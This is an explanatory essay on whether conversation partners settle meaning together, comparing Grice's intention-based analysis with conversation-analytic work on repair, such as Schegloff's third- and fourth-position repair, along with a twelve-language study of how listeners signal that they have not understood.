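# Meaning as something speakers and hearers settle together in conversation

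## What it means to say that meaning is settled in conversation

Conversation analysts, psychologists who study dialogue and some philosophers hold that speakers and hearers settle together what an utterance means. Through replies, corrections and acknowledgements, they arrive at an interpretation that lets both continue the conversation. An older and more familiar view is that the speaker's intention fixes what she means at the moment she speaks, and the hearer has to work it out.

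An invented exchange shows the difference. Ruth and Colin are working in a room where a cold draught is coming through a half-open window. Ruth wants Colin to shut it and asks, "Could you do something about that window?" Colin says, "Sure, it is stuffy in here," and pushes it wide open. Ruth thinks of correcting him but decides that she can put on a jumper. She says "Thanks," and they go back to work.

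Neither Ruth nor Colin said or did anything afterwards that treated her as having asked him to shut the window. She did have that in mind, so one is inclined to say it is what she meant. But Colin believes that he has done what she wanted, and her thanks support that belief. If someone else comes in and complains of the cold, Colin can answer "Ruth asked me to open it" and be taken to be telling the truth.

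### Meaning as intention

*Meaning* (1957), by the Oxford philosopher Paul Grice, is the classic defence of the view that Ruth's intention decides the matter. It opens by separating two uses of the verb "mean". If spots mean measles, the patient has measles, so nobody can sensibly say "Those spots meant measles, but he hadn't got measles." Three rings on a bus bell can mean that the bus is full even if the conductor has made a mistake, and somebody meant that by the rings. Grice calls the first kind natural meaning and the second nonnatural meaning, and talk has the second kind.

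Grice builds his analysis of nonnatural meaning by proposing a condition, finding a case that it wrongly lets in, and adding another condition. The first condition is that the speaker intends to produce a belief in somebody. A man who leaves B's handkerchief near the scene of a murder, so that the detective will suspect B, meets this condition, but he doesn't mean anything by leaving it there. He also hides his intention from the detective, so Grice excludes the case by requiring that the speaker intend the audience to recognise the intention.

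Intending someone to believe something, and intending them to recognise that intention, is not enough for meaning it. Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist on a dish. He intends her to believe that John is dead, and presumably intends her to see that he intends this, but he has not told her so, because the sight of the head is enough to convince her. Grice adds the condition that the audience's recognition of the intention must help produce the effect, and he illustrates it by comparing a photograph with a drawing. A man shows Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X. Mr X would have drawn the same conclusion if he had found the photograph by accident. A drawing of the scene will persuade him only if he thinks the person who made it is trying to inform him and not just doodling. Grice concludes that the man meant something by the drawing but not by the photograph.

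The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* sets out the result as a definition. In slightly simplified form, a speaker S means that *p* by an utterance *u* if and only if, for some audience A, S intends that

(a) *u* brings A to believe that *p*;

(b) A recognises that S intends (a);

(c) A's recognising this is A's reason for believing that *p*.

For requests, the intended effect is an action rather than a belief. Grice gives the example of a greedy man whom he wants out of his room. If he throws a pound note out of the window, the man will go, but Grice means nothing by throwing it. If he points to the door, he does mean something, because he is counting on the man to see what he wants and to leave partly for that reason. The audience must also have some control over the effect. Grice imagines a person who blushes whenever he recognises a special grunt, and denies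 that the grunt means anything, since recognising it causes the blush but is not a reason for it. What a speaker means also excludes her further aims. Ruth wants the window shut so that she will be warm, but a shut window would warm her whether or not Colin recognised that aim, so she did not mean that she should get warm.

Ruth meets every condition in Grice's analysis. She intended Colin to shut the window, intended him to see that she wanted this, and intended that to be his reason for doing it. On this analysis, she therefore meant that he should shut it, as fully as if he had done so. The conditions concern only the speaker's intentions, which can go unfulfilled. Grice writes that if the hearer's recognition of the intention does not produce the response as intended, something has gone wrong with the fulfilment of the speaker's intentions, but he does not say that the speaker meant any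 less.

Later pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context, built a general picture of communication on this. Communication succeeds if and only if the hearer recognises the speaker's intention, which the hearer does by inference. In the encyclopedia's example, Alice asks Bill whether he wants to go to the cinema, and Bill answers that he has to work. Taken literally, this doesn't answer her question. Alice assumes that he is cooperating, looks for something relevant he could be trying to tell her, and concludes that he cannot come. Theorists have since extended this account from hints like Bill's to how hearers choose between senses of a vague or ambiguous phrase, such as "Do something about that window". On this picture, Colin simply drew the wrong inference.

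Critics have raised many objections to the definition. A pupil who tells her teacher that the Battle of Waterloo took place in 1815 means it without hoping to give the teacher a new belief, and a diarist means what she writes though she has no audience. A hearer's reply plays no part in either example, and the diarist is just as much a problem for the view that meaning requires such a reply.

One passage near the end of Grice's paper leaves room for the idea that meaning is settled in conversation. Grice says that people work out what a speaker intended by presuming that she intends what her words normally convey and by looking at the context. For example, a man who calls for a "pump" at a fire does not want a bicycle pump. Sometimes people ask the speaker. In a few hard cases, such as a philosopher explaining an unclear passage in his own work, Grice admits that the speaker's answer does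 not rest on memory and is "more like a decision" about how to take the words. He thinks such cases are too special to matter much, but they are less special if people in ordinary talk often speak before they have quite decided what they mean.

### Shared understanding as an operation

The rival starting point comes from sociology, where Harold Garfinkel founded ethnomethodology. Clayman's *Ethnomethodology* (2001) describes the field as the study of the practical methods ordinary people use to reason in everyday life. Garfinkel disputed the assumption, common in the sociology of his day, that members of a society understand one another because they have acquired a common culture and so have the same knowledge.

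Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, explains the objection by saying that sociologists had in effect pictured shared knowledge as identical contents on the separate memory drums of the period's computers. Garfinkel showed that people given the same very simple sentence explain its sense differently. Someone can reconcile their explanations by showing that they mean the same thing, but the reconciliation is itself an explanation that people may take differently, so it needs reconciling too. No identical content is ever found, yet people still understand one another. Garfinkel concluded that the proper image of a common understanding is "an operation rather than a common intersection of overlapping sets". On this view, understanding is something people do together, by methods that each can recognise the other to be using.

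Ruth and Colin do not understand each other if understanding means having the same thing in mind. If it is an operation, theirs looks complete, with a request, compliance and thanks, and nothing to stop them carrying on. But Ruth knows that Colin got it wrong, and we cannot tell from Garfinkel's image alone how much her knowledge should count. Her knowledge has a role in the account of Schegloff, a sociologist and one of the founders of conversation analysis. He observes that the people whose conduct others interpret are usually present and can intervene in "what would come to be stabilized as the effective understanding of that conduct", as Ruth could have done but did not.

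### Turns, pairs and repair

Studying such operations requires records of them. For *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (1974), Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson drew on about six years of work with tape recordings of natural conversation. They looked for forms of organisation that hold regardless of who is talking or what about, but that people still adapt to the occasion. Invented examples are of little use for this because whoever makes one up has already decided what everyone understood.

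A turn is one speaker's stretch of talk, which may be a single word or several sentences. People almost always talk one at a time, and speakers change with little gap or overlap. Anyone who may want to speak next therefore has to listen closely enough to judge when the current turn is ending and whether the speaker is calling on them.

Some turns come in pairs, which conversation analysts call adjacency pairs. A question calls for an answer, a request calls for acceptance or refusal, and a complaint may call for an apology. Someone who apologises shows that they took the previous turn as a complaint, whatever its grammatical form.

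The next turn in a conversation shows how its speaker understood the one before. Schegloff's example is the answer "Fine" to "How are you?" The person answering shows that they think the other has finished, that they heard a question, and that it was a "how" question rather than one wanting yes or no. They also show what such a question counts as between these two people at that moment, since they might have replied "terrible" or begun a story. They convey all this by answering, without saying it outright. Sacks and colleagues concluded that because participants have to show one another how they understand the talk, an analyst with the recording can see it too, and can check a reading of any turn against how the next speaker treated it. They called this a "proof procedure".

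Repair is the set of practices by which people deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. The piece of talk they go back to is called the trouble source. Speakers do much of the repair themselves, within the same turn. In one of Schegloff's recordings, Marcia explains to her ex-husband, Tony, why their son is flying home instead of driving. She says the top of his car "was ripped off" and, since that could mean torn, adds that somebody helped themselves. A listener can also start a repair, usually in the next turn, which is called other-initiated repair. Tony offers "Stolen", and Marcia confirms it: "Stolen. Right out in front of my house."

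If neither of them catches the problem, the hearer replies based on the wrong reading. The speaker then has another chance to fix it, called third-position repair, which typically begins "No, I mean...". Ruth could have used it when Colin reached for the window. Psychologists use the term "grounding" for the work of making sure that people have understood one another well enough for current purposes.

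### Three claims

The statement that people settle meaning in conversation can express any of three claims, called here the evidence claim, the settlement claim and the constitution claim. These names are not established terms.

According to the evidence claim, replies show participants and analysts how the hearer understood an utterance. Ruth could tell at once from Colin's remark about the stuffy room that he took her to want air. Grice could accept this without revising his account, since it concerns how Colin took her and not what she meant. Every recording in which a speaker learns of a misunderstanding from the reply, and corrects it, supports the claim. Replies are good evidence, but people can fake them, and replies that don't match the hearer's actual understanding count against the claim. Robles's *Misunderstanding as a Resource in Interaction*, based on more than fifty hours of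 video of everyday talk in the United States, argues that people sometimes produce a misunderstanding to avoid open disagreement. Colin may have understood Ruth well and wanted the fresh air. Her "Thanks" is misleading in the same way, since anyone with only a transcript would conclude that she got what she asked for.

To say that meaning is settled in conversation is to say that replies and repairs fix what the parties are then entitled to treat as meant, for practical purposes. Once Ruth has said "Thanks", Colin may consider the favour done and tell other people that she asked for an open window. Ruth can still say ten minutes later that she wanted it shut, but by then she is correcting the record, and she owes him an explanation of why she thanked him.

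People do behave as if there were a record to keep. In Schegloff, in *Conversation Analysis and Socially Shared Cognition*

One of two roommates asks the other what her boyfriend said on the telephone. "Didn't I tell you?" says the other. "No," she answers, but when she hears that he is coming, she remembers and says, "Oh that's right, he's going to Berkeley." She could have treated this as news and avoided admitting that she had forgotten it. Schegloff describes what she did as "bookkeeping", a way of keeping straight who had told whom what. Her admission makes sense if whatever people leave uncorrected will count as settled later.

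The settlement claim would be hard to defend if people who discover such a divergence regularly acted as if the accepted reading had never counted and only the original intention mattered. Grice's followers can accept this claim too, provided they distinguish what Ruth meant from what she let stand.

According to the constitution claim, the two are not always so separate. What Ruth meant was not complete before Colin replied, and the exchange helped to make it. The communication scholar Robert Arundale defends a view of this kind against Grice. The window story as told counts against it, because Ruth could notice that Colin had got her wrong only if she had something to compare his reply with. If she had said "No, I mean shut it", she would have been reporting a wish she already had. A defender can answer that "No, I mean" is one more turn in the exchange, and that it fixes what she meant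 only once Colin goes along with it. But that explains only why her correction prevails between them, which the settlement claim already says.

A slightly different version of the story gives the constitution claim better support. In this version the window rattles as well as letting in a draught, and Ruth is merely bothered by it, with no view about what Colin should do. He opens it wide, the rattling stops, and she says "Thanks, that's what I meant." She had no earlier intention to have it opened, so she is not remembering one. Her answer is like that of Grice's philosopher, except that Colin helped make the decision. A strict follower of Grice will reply that she meant only that he should do something or other, and that her last remark is loose talk. So a vague intention is not enough to establish the constitution claim. Its defenders need cases in which both parties treat a definite meaning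 as the one the speaker had, although neither had it in mind before the reply, and in which calling this loose talk leaves something in the exchange unexplained. Cases in which the speaker could have said beforehand which replies would get her wrong count against the claim.

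## A radio caller, a host and two wars: correcting a misunderstanding after the reply

During the Vietnam War a man rang an American radio phone-in and argued with the host about whether American troops were "there" on behalf of the United Nations. The host was talking about Vietnam and the caller about Korea. They were nearly shouting by the end, and neither found out what had gone wrong until the caller rang back later in the programme. Schegloff analyses the call as a case in which all the usual ways of catching a misunderstanding, which depend on what people show one another by replying, failed.

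### Correcting a reply

Someone who answers "How are you?" with "Fine" shows how he took the question, and the person who asked then shows how she took the answer. If she says "That's good," she shows that she thinks he has finished, that she heard "Fine" as his answer and not as a remark to someone else, and that she counts it as good news. She also passes up the chance to ask for more. Schegloff describes these displays as by-products of what people do with their turns, such as answering or agreeing.

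People show how they have understood something without trying to, so a hearer can reveal a mistake he doesn't know he has made. Most often he has misunderstood what a word refers to or what the speaker was doing in her turn, for example by hearing a complaint when she says she wasn't complaining.

In a recording from a civil defence headquarters, the press officer, Annie, wants information for the media. She asks the chief engineer, Zebrach, which ones are closed and which are open. "Most of them," he says, and starts pointing out shelters, "This, this, this, this." Annie says, "I don't mean on the shelters, I mean on the roads." Zebrach says "Oh!", and after eight seconds he checks that she wants to know about the closed ones and begins again with Broadway. Annie's correction is called third-position repair because it comes in third position, after her question in first and Zebrach's pointing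 in second.

Schegloff found that people build these corrections from up to four components, nearly always in the same order. Annie used only two. All four occur in a high-school student's call to a radio programme about juvenile crime in the suburbs. He had said that suburban kids don't usually rob to get the thing they take. Much later the host mentioned "the kid who robs a store" and gets away by car, which was not the sort of offence the student had been talking about.

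The student begins with "No", which is the initiation. Speakers use "no", sometimes repeated or joined with "oh", to warn the hearer that they are about to hold up the conversation to put something right. It doesn't signal disagreement here, since the student goes on to clarify his own earlier words, not the host's.

Next comes an acceptance, "I realize that too." Speakers omit this component more often than any other, and use it almost only when the hearer has taken the earlier turn as a complaint and responded with an apology, an excuse or something similar. In another recording, Bonnie has invited her on-and-off boyfriend, Jim, to a New Year's Eve party, and he won't commit. She grumbles that a lot of people are saying "maybe" and that it is bugging her. Jim says he is sorry. She accepts the apology with "No, that's okay," and adds that she can understand, because the party was a late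 idea.

The student then rejects the host's reading, saying "I don't mean these people who're committing major crimes." Speakers say "I don't mean X" when a hearer has misunderstood what a word refers to, and "I'm not" followed by an action when the hearer has misunderstood what they were doing. Portia, trying to wind up a telephone call, tells her sister Agnes that she'll probably see her one of these days. Agnes hears a complaint about a missed visit and starts making excuses, and Portia says, "I'm not asking you to come down." A speaker can also reject a reading without naming it, by saying "I don't mean that."

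The repair itself comes last. The student says he means "just" school vandalism, like broken windows. Most speakers begin the repair with "I mean". They then contrast the sense they want with the mistaken one, reword what they first said, make it more specific or explain it. Occasionally a speaker repeats the original more clearly. If the hearer has taken a joke seriously, the speaker usually says something like "I was just kidding" and drops the matter.

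Speakers take some trouble to keep to this order. The student had already started the repair with "But I mean," when he broke off, put in the rejection, and began "I mean" again. Speakers who depart from the order seem to have a reason. Kathy teased two dinner guests, Frieda and Reuben, for getting dressed up just to see her and her husband. Reuben offered an excuse, "Don't you recognize my uniform?", and Kathy answered, "Yes. No, I meant Frieda was wearing a fancy dress." If she had opened with the usual "No", he would have thought she didn't recognise the uniform and was turning down his excuse.

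The repair proper comes at the end because it gives the hearer something to answer. Annie in effect asks her question again, and Zebrach answers again, this time about roads. Schegloff argues that the main purpose of the correction is to bring back the moment just after the first turn, so that the hearer can replace his reply with one that fits.

A third-position repair does not have to come in the third turn. When a fire dispatcher asked for a house number, the caller said, "No phone." The dispatcher said, "Sir?" and the caller replied, "No phone at all." Only then did the dispatcher see the mistake and say, "No, I mean the house number." The student's correction came after more than a page of transcript. In both calls, the speaker made the correction in the turn after the hearer had said something that was recognisably a response to the earlier words.

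### When the hearer notices first

Sometimes hearers discover and correct their own misunderstandings, which Schegloff calls fourth-position repair. Just after the beginning of the year, Marty, a researcher visiting a research organisation, asked the receptionist, "Loes, do you have a calendar?" Loes, who also looked after the supplies, said "Yeah" and reached for the one on her desk. She had apparently taken him to want to borrow it, perhaps to check a date. Marty then asked, "Do you have one that hangs on the wall?", which he wouldn't need just to check a date. "Oh, you want one," said Loes, and Marty said "Yeah."

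Hearers usually correct a misunderstanding as Loes did, with an "Oh" followed by the new reading. The first speaker confirms it, and the hearer can then respond differently to the original turn. For example, a civil defence director named Lehroff rang the manager of a municipal truck yard at home and said "Phil!" to the person who answered. The manager's son, who was also called Phil, replied "Yeh." He realised the mistake only when Lehroff asked about requests for trucks. "Oh you want my daddy," he said. Lehroff confirmed it, and the son explained that his father was out of town at a convention.

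Schegloff had only a handful of fourth-position cases, and he asks readers to treat his account of them with special caution. His theory predicts that such cases will be rare, because people catch nearly all trouble earlier, but there is still little evidence for the pattern. Some readers doubted even the calendar exchange, taking Marty's second question as already a third-position repair in an unusual form. Schegloff replied that Marty presented himself as asking a further question, not as correcting anyone. Even if he had been correcting Loes about which calendar he meant, her "Oh, you want one" dealt instead with whether he wanted to keep a calendar or borrow it.

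Each new turn gives its speaker the same options. In a conversation that A starts with B, B takes the fourth turn. He can respond to A's last turn in the ordinary way or ask her what she meant by it. If her last turn shows that she misread what he said in the second turn, he can correct her, which is third-position repair. If it shows him that he misread what she said in the first turn, he can say so, which is fourth-position repair. In the fifth turn, A has the same options, each shifted along by one turn. So for a while after any utterance, somebody can still correct how it was understood, and they can do so again whenever anyone refers back to it.

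Schegloff calls these positions the last defence of "intersubjectivity", or mutual understanding, that the structure of conversation provides. Nobody has to set out to check anything, because a reply shows how the previous speaker was understood, and that speaker normally talks next. After these positions, the ordinary run of turns provides no further chance to catch the error. If A and B still understand each other differently, they will find out only if one of them happens to return to the subject.

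### Letting it pass

When a listener seems to have misunderstood, the speaker can treat his reply as a joke instead of correcting him. When one New York janitor asked another, James, whether he had got his "thing" today, meaning his tax refund, James said that he kept his thing with him all the time. The others corrected him, and he said he knew what they meant and was just kidding. They could instead have laughed and waited for his serious answer.

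She may also pretend that nothing has gone wrong. Ann tells her sister Betty on the telephone that her husband, Bud, might go back up to the boat. She says he is out on his bike and thought he'd get a paper. Betty concludes that he "didn't go golfing then". Ann, who has started talking at the same time, takes this as a remark about herself. She says she can't go in a boat for a long time because "he", possibly her doctor, has told her no boating and no golf.

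Betty says "Awww," a suitable answer to the complaint, and then asks, "Bud wasn't playing golf?" instead of saying that she meant Bud. Ann says "No," and Betty says "Oh."

Betty asks her question again as if for the first time, changing it to fit. She drops "then", which had tied the remark to the news of Bud's bike ride. She says "Bud" instead of "he", which might now refer to whoever had forbidden Ann to go boating. She had first said "Oh" when she made her own inference, but now she says it after Ann's answer, as though she had only just learned that Bud wasn't golfing. Schegloff notes that Betty had known this for some time, and warns analysts not to assume that people say "oh" at the moment they learn something.

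Betty's "Awww" makes it look as if she accepts Ann's reading of her remark, and Schegloff grants that speakers sometimes prefer this to correcting the hearer. In a footnote he adds that a speaker may let a misunderstanding pass and never come back to it. So the absence of a repair doesn't guarantee that the reply rested on an acceptable understanding. Ruth's "Thanks" to Colin is an invented example of this, and recordings contain real ones.

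### The two wars

To correct a misreading, the speaker also has to see what it is. Another radio caller had lost his driving licence and mentioned that he worked at a driving school. The host assumed he was an instructor and wondered how he could make a living. "What do you do at school?" he asked. The caller couldn't see how the question followed from anything he had said, so he couldn't correct the assumption behind it. He said "Excuse me?", got the same question again, and asked what the host meant. The host said, "Well you work at a driving school, right?" The caller then explained that he only went to the motor vehicle office and the like, and wasn't an instructor yet.

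In the call about the two wars, neither the caller nor the host was puzzled. They were discussing leaving Vietnam, and the caller thought that if the South Vietnamese government didn't go along with a settlement, the Americans would just leave. The host compared this with Korea. He had been in Seoul during the armistice talks and had seen groups in the streets haranguing crowds against any peace. He said neither the North nor the South Koreans had been willing to let their allies stop fighting. The caller objected that those weren't the conditions that prevailed "there now".

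The host answered that America was concerned for South Vietnam's territorial integrity, "which is why we're there". The caller asked, "Aren't we there because of U.N. doctrine?" By this point "there" meant Vietnam to the host and Korea to the caller. The host asked the caller where he had got that "cockeyed idea". The caller said, "What do you mean," which might have been a chance to clear up the misunderstanding, but the host took him to be asking which idea was cockeyed and said, "U.N. doctrine."

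They then argued about whether there was a U.N. flag there. The host said he would refrain from telling the caller that he didn't know what he was talking about, and the caller said he wished the host would. The host told him to change his newspaper. They agreed that the caller would look it up and ring again.

Throughout the quarrel, each man's replies showed plainly what he believed. But each put the other's remarks down to ignorance or rudeness, so neither looked for a misunderstanding. A speaker can start a third-position repair only if he thinks the reply has missed his meaning, and he argues instead if he thinks the other person has understood him but is wrong about the facts.

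After several other calls, the caller got back on the air and cited page 717 of the 1968 *World Almanac*, which put the troops under the U.N. command. The host told him several times to wait a minute, then said, "Oh, you're talking about Vietnam," which was the war the host himself had in mind. "I'm talking about Korea," said the caller. "Oh," said the host, and after a pause he explained that he had been arguing because he thought the caller meant Vietnam. The caller said they had misunderstood each other, the host apologised, and they said good night.

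Schegloff points out that the men got this second chance only because the programme took calls from the public. Husbands and wives, employers and employees, or heads of state can part on equally bad terms with more at stake. Some settings also leave less room for correction. He cites a study by the sociologist Graham Button that found no third-position repair in job interviews.

Ekberg (2012), in *Addressing a Source of Trouble Outside of the Repair Space*, examined one telephone call in which a misunderstanding lasted beyond the exchange where it arose. Michelle, who coordinates home care for older people in Australia, rang a client, Barry, to tell him who would fill in for two absent care workers. After dealing with his grocery service, she moved on to a different service and said that Emma would be coming on Thursday, adding, "I think you had her last time." Barry said, "I had Suzanne."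 Michelle asked him twice to confirm this, and he did. She yielded somewhat but kept mentioning that her paperwork listed Emma for the visit. Barry accepted the arrangement with "either, yes", and Michelle thanked him and was about to end the call when he said he had thought she was talking about the grocery.

Barry had already accepted the visit, so he didn't give a new answer but explained how they had come to contradict each other. Ekberg concludes that people can use repair only while the question or request it concerns is still open, and that afterwards they can only account for what happened. The two-wars call is a slightly less clear example than Ekberg thinks. Once the host knew that the caller meant Korea, he agreed that "we are there now under U.N. auspices", which looks very like a new answer to the question he had mocked earlier. But the caller had reopened the subject by ringing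 back, so the question was arguably open again.

### An endless regress?

If people misread one another's replies this badly, analysts can too. Talbot Taylor and Deborah Cameron argued in *Analysing Conversation* (1987) that analysing a turn by the next one can never establish for certain what the turn was doing. As Schegloff reports the objection, an analyst who wants to understand a turn has to look at how the next speaker took it. But the next turn is also an utterance, so the analyst has to interpret it by looking at the one after, and so on for ever. In Annie's case, the analyst would use her correction to work out that Zebrach had answered about shelters, and Zebrach's "Oh!" to work out that she had made a correction. He would then need another turn to interpret the "Oh!"

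Schegloff answers that third- and fourth-position repair give people a place to catch any misreading that a reply reveals. Once those positions have passed without anyone starting a repair, the parties may treat the understandings they have displayed as ratified. Analysts may do the same, because the parties themselves do, until something in the talk gives them reason to reconsider. He admits that the test isn't foolproof, partly because of Betty's case.

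The answer falls short of proof, because the analyst can establish that nobody started a repair only by recognising that "Awww" was sympathy and not a correction, which means interpreting one more turn. Weber (2003) makes a related criticism in *There Is No Objective Subjectivity in the Study of Social Interaction*. Conversation analysts define repair by its purpose, which nobody can see or hear directly on a recording, so researchers must have some idea of what a repair looks like before they start collecting examples. Weber accepts that the procedure isn't circular, because new examples can overturn the first idea, but denies that it gives neutral access to how the participants understood things.

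Still, the regress is a problem only for someone who relies solely on the next turn. According to van Burgsteden (2023), in *Next-turn proof procedure*, analysts can also study how speakers regularly use a form of words, at which points in a conversation and together with what else. We can tell that Annie has asked a question before Zebrach replies. Van Burgsteden also reports that Schegloff warned in 1996 against treating the hearer's understanding of a turn as decisive about its import. A turn has a meaning however the next speaker understands it, and even if nobody replies.

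Schegloff seems right about what entitles people to go on talking. They carry on until there is a reason to stop, without first proving that they have understood each other. The host's reading of "there" lasted through a whole quarrel, until the caller came back with an almanac.

### What "I don't mean that" refers to

These corrections strongly support the claim that replies are evidence of how a hearer took an utterance. Annie, Lehroff and the student each learned of the misunderstanding from a reply, or had it pointed out to them after one. Replies need careful reading, though, because people choose them. Van Burgsteden describes the cross-examination of the alleged victim in a rape trial. The defence lawyer suggested that she had known the defendant was interested in her. After more than a second, she said that the defendant had asked her how she'd been, "just stuff like that". She avoided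 confirming the suggestion, but it would be a mistake to infer that she had missed the lawyer's point.

In *Third Turn Repair*, Schegloff discusses a man who told a radio host that he had had "a very good time" in the forces, heard "Mm hm", and added that there had been nothing lewd about it. An analyst may not be able to tell why he added this. He may have been clarifying his own words, or he may have been responding to a suggestive tone in the host's "Mm hm" that the transcript doesn't record.

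The settlement claim is that replies and repairs fix what people may go on to treat as meant. Its best support comes from corrections that may not be entirely honest. In a group therapy session for teenagers, the therapist, Dan, said that a boy called Al pulls people onto his side as "part of his power drive". Al's friend Roger took this as an attack and said, "Well so do I." Dan said, "Yeah. I'm not criticizing," and while he was still speaking Roger said, "Oh you want to talk about him." Dan said "let's just talk", and Roger said "Alright."

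Dan's remark sounds like criticism, and he may have meant it that way and backed down when he saw how Roger reacted. We can't tell from the transcript, and Roger didn't ask. Once Roger had accepted the correction, they went on as if Dan had only been raising a topic. People evidently give a speaker the authority, within limits, to say what she was doing, without checking whether her account is true.

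Barry's motive for explaining himself late also fits the claim that speakers and hearers settle meaning together. Ekberg suggests that, as an older man who had apparently forgotten which care worker came to his home, he risked leaving doubts about his mental competence. He kept that interpretation from standing by saying he had been thinking of the groceries.

The constitution claim, that what was meant isn't complete until the reply, fits this exchange much less well. When Annie says "I don't mean on the shelters, I mean on the roads," she appeals to what she meant before Zebrach spoke. Schegloff distinguishes correcting a misunderstanding from correcting oneself. A woman who says that she read a story today and then adds "well not today, maybe yesterday" is taking back her own word. Annie had not said "shelters"; that is the reading she attributes to Zebrach, and she couldn't reject it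 as wrong without something to compare it with. Before Zebrach replied, she could have told anyone that a list of shelters wasn't what she wanted.

Lehroff's case is much the same. For a few turns the son's "Yeh" settled who was on the line, and Lehroff was entitled to start talking about trucks. When the mistake came out, both treated the call as having been for the father from the start. In the radio case, the caller with the almanac looked up Korea.

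A defender of the constitution claim could point out that people say "I mean" after the reply, and sometimes add to what they had said before. In one phone call, Belle, who is visiting the city where her old friend Alice lives, rings to say hello, and they discuss meeting. Alice suggests a bite to eat, and Belle says, "No, don't prepare anything." Alice says that she isn't going to prepare, they'll just have whatever there is. "No! I don't mean that," says Belle. She explains that she will probably be spending the day with someone else and they'll go out to lunch, so a cup of coffee or something would be fine, but Alice shouldn't bother with anything else.

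Schegloff thinks the misunderstanding comes from two possible senses of Belle's words, "don't make anything fancy" and "don't make anything at all". The coffee doesn't fit either sense exactly. Belle may have thought of it only when Alice's answer forced her to say what she did want. If so, part of what she ended up meaning arose only after the reply.

A follower of Grice can say that Belle meant all along that Alice shouldn't make her a meal, and then added a new remark about coffee. That seems the simpler description, because Belle rejects Alice's reading at once, before she has worked out how to put her own. She may not have decided everything she meant, but she already knew that Alice had misunderstood her.

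## Twelve languages: how listeners signal that they have not understood

Zebrach started pointing out shelters when Annie wanted to know about roads because he did not realize he had misunderstood her. A listener who notices a problem can deal with it before answering, by saying "Huh?", "Which ones?" or "You mean the roads?" The speaker then repeats, explains or confirms, and the conversation resumes. This is called other-initiated repair, and Tony used it when he offered Marcia the word "Stolen".

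Most of what conversation analysts knew about how listeners signal that they have not understood came from English. Schegloff found it hard to imagine a society without a similar system. The anthropologist Elinor Ochs, who had worked in Samoa, thought that people everywhere clarify what they say, but in ways that differ between cultures. To find out who was right, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, compared recordings of conversation in twelve languages.

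### Collecting the cases

The languages come from eight families and five continents. Five are Indo-European: Dutch, English, Icelandic, Italian and Russian. The others are Cha'palaa from Ecuador, Siwu from Ghana, Lao, Taiwan Mandarin, Murrinh-Patha from northern Australia, Argentine Sign Language, and Yélî Dnye, a language of Island Melanesia with no known relatives. For each language, a researcher filmed families and friends talking, often while they ate, cooked or played games, and transcribed about four hours of the recordings. The team took ten-minute segments from as many different conversations as possible, so that no one group would dominate, and collected every repair that a listener started in those segments.

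In 48.5 hours of talk, listeners signalled 2,053 times that they had not understood, or about once every 1.4 minutes. After one such signal, the next came within just over four minutes 95% of the time.

For each case the researchers noted what the listener said or signed, whether this was a first or a later attempt, whether the trouble source was a question or an answer, whether there was noise or overlapping talk, and whether the listener was busy with something else. All the researchers helped draw up the coding scheme and coded the same English examples as a check. The analysis used only categories on which the coders agreed at least 75% of the time, or reached 0.66 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that discounts agreement by chance. The statistical models also allowed for family relationships between languages, since Dutch and Icelandic, for example, might behave alike because they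 descend from a common ancestor.

### "Huh?", "Who?" and "She had a boy?"

In an American recording, someone says, "Oh Sibbie's sister had a baby boy." The listener asks, "Who?", the speaker says, "Sibbie's sister," and the listener says, "Oh really?" *Formats for other-initiation of repair across languages* (Dingemanse, Blythe and Dirksmeyer, 2014) uses this exchange as its model of the whole repair procedure.

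"Who?" is a restricted request, meaning a request about one part of what the speaker said. It shows the speaker that the listener understood the news about the baby and needs only the name repeated. A listener who had caught hardly anything could have said "Huh?" This is an open request, which doesn't identify the part that caused the problem, and the speaker usually responds by repeating everything. A listener who had heard nearly everything but wasn't sure of the last word might have asked, "She had a boy?" This is a restricted offer, also known as a candidate understanding, in which the listener proposes a version of what the speaker said and the speaker only has to confirm it.

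Only the "Who?" version comes from the recording. The others are invented to go with the same piece of news:

| Type | Listener | Speaker | Listener's share of the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open request | "Huh?" | "Sibbie's sister had a baby boy." | 1 of 7 |
| Restricted request | "Who?" | "Sibbie's sister." | 1 of 3 |
| Restricted offer | "She had a boy?" | "Yeah." | 4 of 5 |

In the twelve-language study, open requests, restricted requests and restricted offers made up 92% of cases on average, and the rest combined these types. In nearly half of all cases the listener repeated at least part of the speaker's turn, but rarely all of it. Written out, open requests averaged 3.7 characters, restricted requests 10.4 and restricted offers 13.0.

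The types also differ in how much they reveal about the listener's grasp of the turn. The 2014 paper explains this with a ladder that the psychologist Herbert Clark built on the philosopher J. L. Austin's work. A listener has to attend to the speaker, then identify the words, then recognise what the speaker means by them, and then consider what the speaker is proposing. Each step depends on the ones before it. Someone who asks "Who?" must have identified some words and noticed that they referred to a person, while "Huh?" shows only that the listener noticed the speaker saying something. The ladder sets only the minimum understanding each question requires, so someone who has understood every word can still say "Huh?"

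"Huh?" sounds similar across languages. It is *ha* in Icelandic, *hã* in Chintang, a language of Nepal, and a long *a* in Cha'palaa and Murrinh-Patha. It is always one syllable, with a low front vowel and no consonant at the end. If it starts with a consonant, that is an *h* or a catch in the throat. Its intonation tends to match the way the language asks questions, which is why it falls in Icelandic and Cha'palaa. The 2014 paper points out that "bibibi" could in principle do the same job. It suggests that "Huh?" sounds alike everywhere because listeners have to get in quickly, before the talk moves on, and a short syllable made with the mouth nearly at rest is the fastest thing to say.

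English "what" can belong to either of the first two types, depending on its intonation. With rising intonation, it is a request to repeat the whole turn. In one of Schegloff's recordings, Shane says, "Lemme have some," and Michael says "What" with falling intonation. Shane then specifies that he wants saline solution instead of repeating his request.

### Which one people choose

Dingemanse and colleagues found that circumstances affected listeners' choice of request in the same way in every language. Listeners used an open request an estimated 39% of the time when nothing disturbed the talk. The figure rose to 78% when there was noise, and to 76% both when people talked over each other and when the listener was doing something else. In a Murrinh-Patha example from the 2014 paper, while another woman was talking, Carol told Maggie, who is hard of hearing, that a man was her uncle. Maggie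 said "Aa?" and Carol repeated herself.

Open requests were rarer after an answer, at 9%, presumably because someone who has asked a question has some idea what to expect. They were also less common, at 16%, when other talk had come in between, since "Huh?" normally refers to what the speaker has just said. If one attempt at repair failed, the next was usually more specific, and listeners followed one "Huh?" with another only about 17% of the time.

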